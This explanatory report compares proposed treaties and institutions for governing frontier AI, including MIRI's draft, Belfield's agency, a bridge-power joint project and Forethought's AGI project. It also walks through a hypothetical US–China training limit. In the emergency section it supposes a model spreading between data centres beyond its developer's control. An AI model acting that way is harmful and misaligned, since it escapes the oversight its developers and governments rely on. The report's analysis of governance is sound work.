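| Few draft, legislatures approve | Each negotiating government, then each legislature | The negotiators; a legislature can only send them back | After the bargaining but before approval |
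| Leaders set limits, open bodies do the rest | Leaders on limits; members of the open bodies on standards and benefits | Each group in its own field | Standards throughout; limits late and perhaps only in part |

### Who would found, join and oversee the proposed institutions?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of the most detailed draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. The four institutions Belfield proposed in 2024 begin with domestic law and end with a joint AI project among allies.

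*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier AI together. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would start with a broad organisation that includes companies and civil society.

| Proposal | Who starts it | Who may join | Who oversees it |
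|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Other states | A council of the two founders, which may later admit others |
| Belfield | National governments, then the United States and its allies | For advanced chips, states with certified rules | An International AI Agency |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized economies with AI talent and computing power | Founding members, research partners and others in between | Member governments, with appointed managers in daily control |
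| Bayer | The European Union | Major states, companies, research institutes and civil-society groups | The members, with a government veto over basic standards |

MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²² calculations and ban those above 10²⁴, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's strictest duties. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. It would appoint the head of a technical body and could veto that body's decisions. Other members could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore these and adopt its own without the other members' approval. In the draft, Scher and colleagues deliberately limit how many parties must agree to a change so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

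If Canada joined, a Canadian laboratory would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors to carry out a run between the two thresholds. Canada could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious data centre in Texas, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States could block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

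If Canada wanted to leave, it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable every cluster of more than 16 leading chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The same rule would apply to the United States and China, but nobody could easily enforce it against them.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented an earlier version as work in progress. That version relied on an international agency modelled on the IAEA. The later draft still has a technical body, but places it under a council with two seats, whereas the IAEA's board has 35.

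MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles, including one on withdrawal but none on how a country joins or what domestic approval it needs. This gap is significant because Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–China halt that nobody else joined would probably last only a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up. They expect the two powers to attract nearly everyone by offering security and access to permitted AI infrastructure, with sanctions where stronger incentives are needed. A government that joins to escape sanctions has only weakly consented.

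Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state and would probably not let it sign an agreement as one. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear plants without being a party to the NPT.

Belfield puts domestic consent first. Governments would require risk assessments before large training runs, and an International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor the national rules. The agency would grow out of a network of AI safety institutes from ten countries and the EU. It would also promote research and access to AI, which would give members a reason to support it. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips.

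Legislatures could debate most of this before any treaty existed, so the public would learn the terms early. But chip suppliers would have great power over everyone else, and agreements with adversaries would come only in the last phase of the joint project. China would therefore face institutions that the United States and its allies had already built. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades. It was also meant to build partly on President Biden's order on frontier models, which has since been revoked.

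The bridge-power plan is an agreement to build AI rather than to limit it. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide whether to license the models or publish them, and suggest that each member's rights could depend on what it contributes. They put the cost of a leading training run at $0.5 billion in 2025 and project $6.6 billion by 2028, which they consider affordable for a group but hard for a single mid-sized country to sustain. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have moved to American laboratories and may not want to return.

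If the plan worked, mid-sized countries would have something to bargain with when the United States and China negotiated limits. It would also add another frontier developer that would have to agree to those limits. The partnership would depend on American chips at first, so the United States could obstruct it without being a member.

The organisation Bayer proposes comes closest to a broad mandate. Its first aim would be to prevent a worldwide catastrophe from AI, and its founding text would not mention human rights, because governments disagree about them. Independent working groups would develop the technical standards, and members could add optional protocols later. For leverage, it would keep a register of the interfaces through which other software uses advanced models, and member states could cut off those who broke its rules.

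The narrow aim should make agreement among governments easier, but it leaves out a subject that many civil-society groups would join the talks to discuss. The register would also miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Bayer does not specify whether each government would have a veto or whether governments could veto only as a group. If each had a veto, a single government could block the basic standards.

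### A US–China training limit, step by step

The times and probabilities in this hypothetical case are assumptions. The United States and China want a three-year ban on training runs above 10²⁷ calculations. They could sign a private deal after three months, but they add steps to obtain other people's consent.

| Step | Time | Who has agreed by the end | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talks | Months 1–3 | The two leaders | 21% chance of a leak |
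| Company consultation | Months 4–5 | The two leaders, with advice from those who must comply | Chance of a leak rises to 47%; lobbying |
| Publication and signature | Months 6–7 | The two leaders, after public criticism | Companies may rush to start large runs |
| Ratification | Months 8–15 | Both countries' legislatures | Eight months' delay; possible rejection |
| Accession | From month 8 | Each government that joins | Concessions; slower amendments |
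| Review | Month 39 | All members, if they renew | Uncertainty and new demands |

Forty officials know about the private talks. If each has a 0.2% chance of leaking each month, the chance of at least one leak in three months is 21%. A company that hears of the limit has good reason to start its largest training run immediately. The negotiators can weaken that incentive by applying the limit to any run unfinished when the agreement takes effect.

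Sixty more people from developers, chip makers, data centre operators and independent research groups then join for two months. The total chance of a leak rises to 47%, but the text improves. Engineers might point out that developers often restart failed runs, so the text must specify whether abandoned attempts count. They might also warn that a company could train several models below the limit and combine them.

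The companies have a lot to lose. Scher estimated the market for CFCs at about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol, and compared this with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Sales and share values are different measures, but the gap is still very large. The leading developer may ask for a limit just above the size of its own next model, which would stop rivals from overtaking it. Smaller developers therefore need a hearing too, and none of the companies should have a vote.

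In the sixth month the two governments publish everything except an annex on inspection methods. They allow two months for comments and announce a pause on training runs above the limit. Dutch and South Korean officials can object if the agreement depends on their tracking chip equipment but gives them no say. The negotiators publish the changes they accept and their reasons for refusing the others, and then the two leaders sign.

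Ratification takes eight months, about as long as the US Senate took to approve New START after it was signed in April 2010. The president would need a law giving the government power to stop an oversized training run anyway, and Congress could approve the agreement in that same law. Approval by China's legislature would add legal force but little independent consent. Until Congress acts, the American side of the standstill depends largely on companies' goodwill.

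Other countries can join as soon as the two leaders have signed. If the leading developers stop in month seven and the next group is two years behind, that group could reach the same level around month 31. That would give Washington and Beijing 16 months after ratification to bring in the governments that matter most. They could offer new members the inspection reports and a vote on later changes. Each additional vote would make the limit harder to adjust, but a government that can help change the terms is more likely to accept them.

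The agreement takes effect in month 15. The first review comes two years later, in month 39, and the limit expires in month 51 unless members renew it. Members would need the review even if they were satisfied with the politics. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued for three years, a run at the limit could produce a capability that would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start.

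### What could latecomers still change?

A country that joins in month 20 has missed the private talks, the comment period and both legislative debates. Publishing the text before signature helps only governments that notice it in time and have experts to read it. The founders could also include a reopening clause, which would require them to hold a conference if enough members ask for one.

The 1963 test ban has a reopening clause, and members without nuclear weapons used it in 1991 to call a conference on banning underground tests as well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could each veto amendments. Washington and London opposed the change, so the treaty stayed as it was. Under a reopening clause, founders may have to explain a refusal in public, but they can still block changes unless they give up the veto.

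Independent inspection would also help latecomers, most of whom have no satellites or intelligence agencies that could check on a superpower. MIRI's draft requires the technical body to give all its information to the United States and China, with no matching duty to other members. Inspectors whom the founders cannot dismiss, and who report their conclusions to every member, would serve latecomers better. The two powers might resist this even if the technical details stayed confidential, since such inspectors could embarrass either of them.

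### When should the founders' powers expire?

Founders can use an agreement to preserve their lead, and they have little reason to give up their privileges later. An expiry date gives the other members some bargaining power, but they may be able to use it only once. The NPT's first term ended in 1995, and the non-nuclear states could have insisted on a short extension. Instead, they agreed to make the treaty permanent in return for promises that included a stronger review process. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document.

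Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging precedent. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States wanted to negotiate with a small group to reach a deal quickly, and secured favourable interim terms by promising to renegotiate them. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. The American company that had managed the system lost that role, and the US share of the vote, originally about 61%, could no longer exceed 40%.

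Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States and eight allies would found the project and invite other countries, including China, to join. The paper concedes that this group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but suggests that nothing broader may be feasible. The terms are explicitly interim, and permanent ones would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

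The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15%, and countries in good standing 10%. Newcomers could buy the remaining 23%. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any amendment, including one that reduced its own share.

Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. Under the draft treaty, it could then take every major decision alone. In Forethought's explanation of the plan, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, but the draft treaty leaves out that safeguard. The plan also gives the leaders of every founding country a switch that can shut down the project's data centres, which might restrain the United States more than a vote would.

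Intelsat's other members could bargain because the network was of little use without their ground stations and telephone traffic. Five years after AGI, the United States might need its partners much less. A fixed date for talks before that point, with a default that applied if the talks failed, would protect the partners better. For instance, the founders' extra votes could lapse automatically while the limits on training stayed in force. Letting the whole agreement expire would be riskier, because a founder that wanted to resume large training runs would only have to wait.

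### Consultation and emergencies

Governments may also consult people after deciding. In the training-limit case, an official could listen to sixty experts and change nothing. Published minutes make this easier to detect, because outsiders can compare what people asked for with what changed. The minutes can also show that a clause came from the company that gained most from it.

Publishing records of the talks immediately would make officials and companies more guarded. The US Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. AI negotiators could publish the minutes of their consultation with companies alongside the draft text, and keep the leaders' exchanges private for longer. Publishing minutes can't force anyone to listen, though, and the people who write them can leave out the most awkward parts.

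In an emergency, even a two-month comment period may be too long. If a model began to spread between data centres and its developer could not stop it, few people would want to wait for a vote in Congress. Leaders could order a temporary halt and seek approval afterwards. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could tighten the thresholds at once, but keeping the change beyond thirty days would require the Council's approval. Either the United States or China could block that approval, but no other member could.

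The effect of a time limit on emergency powers depends on who decides whether the limit applies. A 1973 American law generally requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 President Obama continued air operations over Libya beyond 60 days, arguing that they were not "hostilities". An AI agreement could require legislatures to approve any second extension of a halt. It could also let inspectors, rather than the leaders who ordered the halt, report whether the danger had passed.

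Much of the consultation could also happen before an emergency. Governments could publish a standby text now, take comments from companies and other countries, and ask legislatures to approve a temporary halt in advance. The leaders would then have to decide only whether to use the text, though it might not fit the accident they faced.
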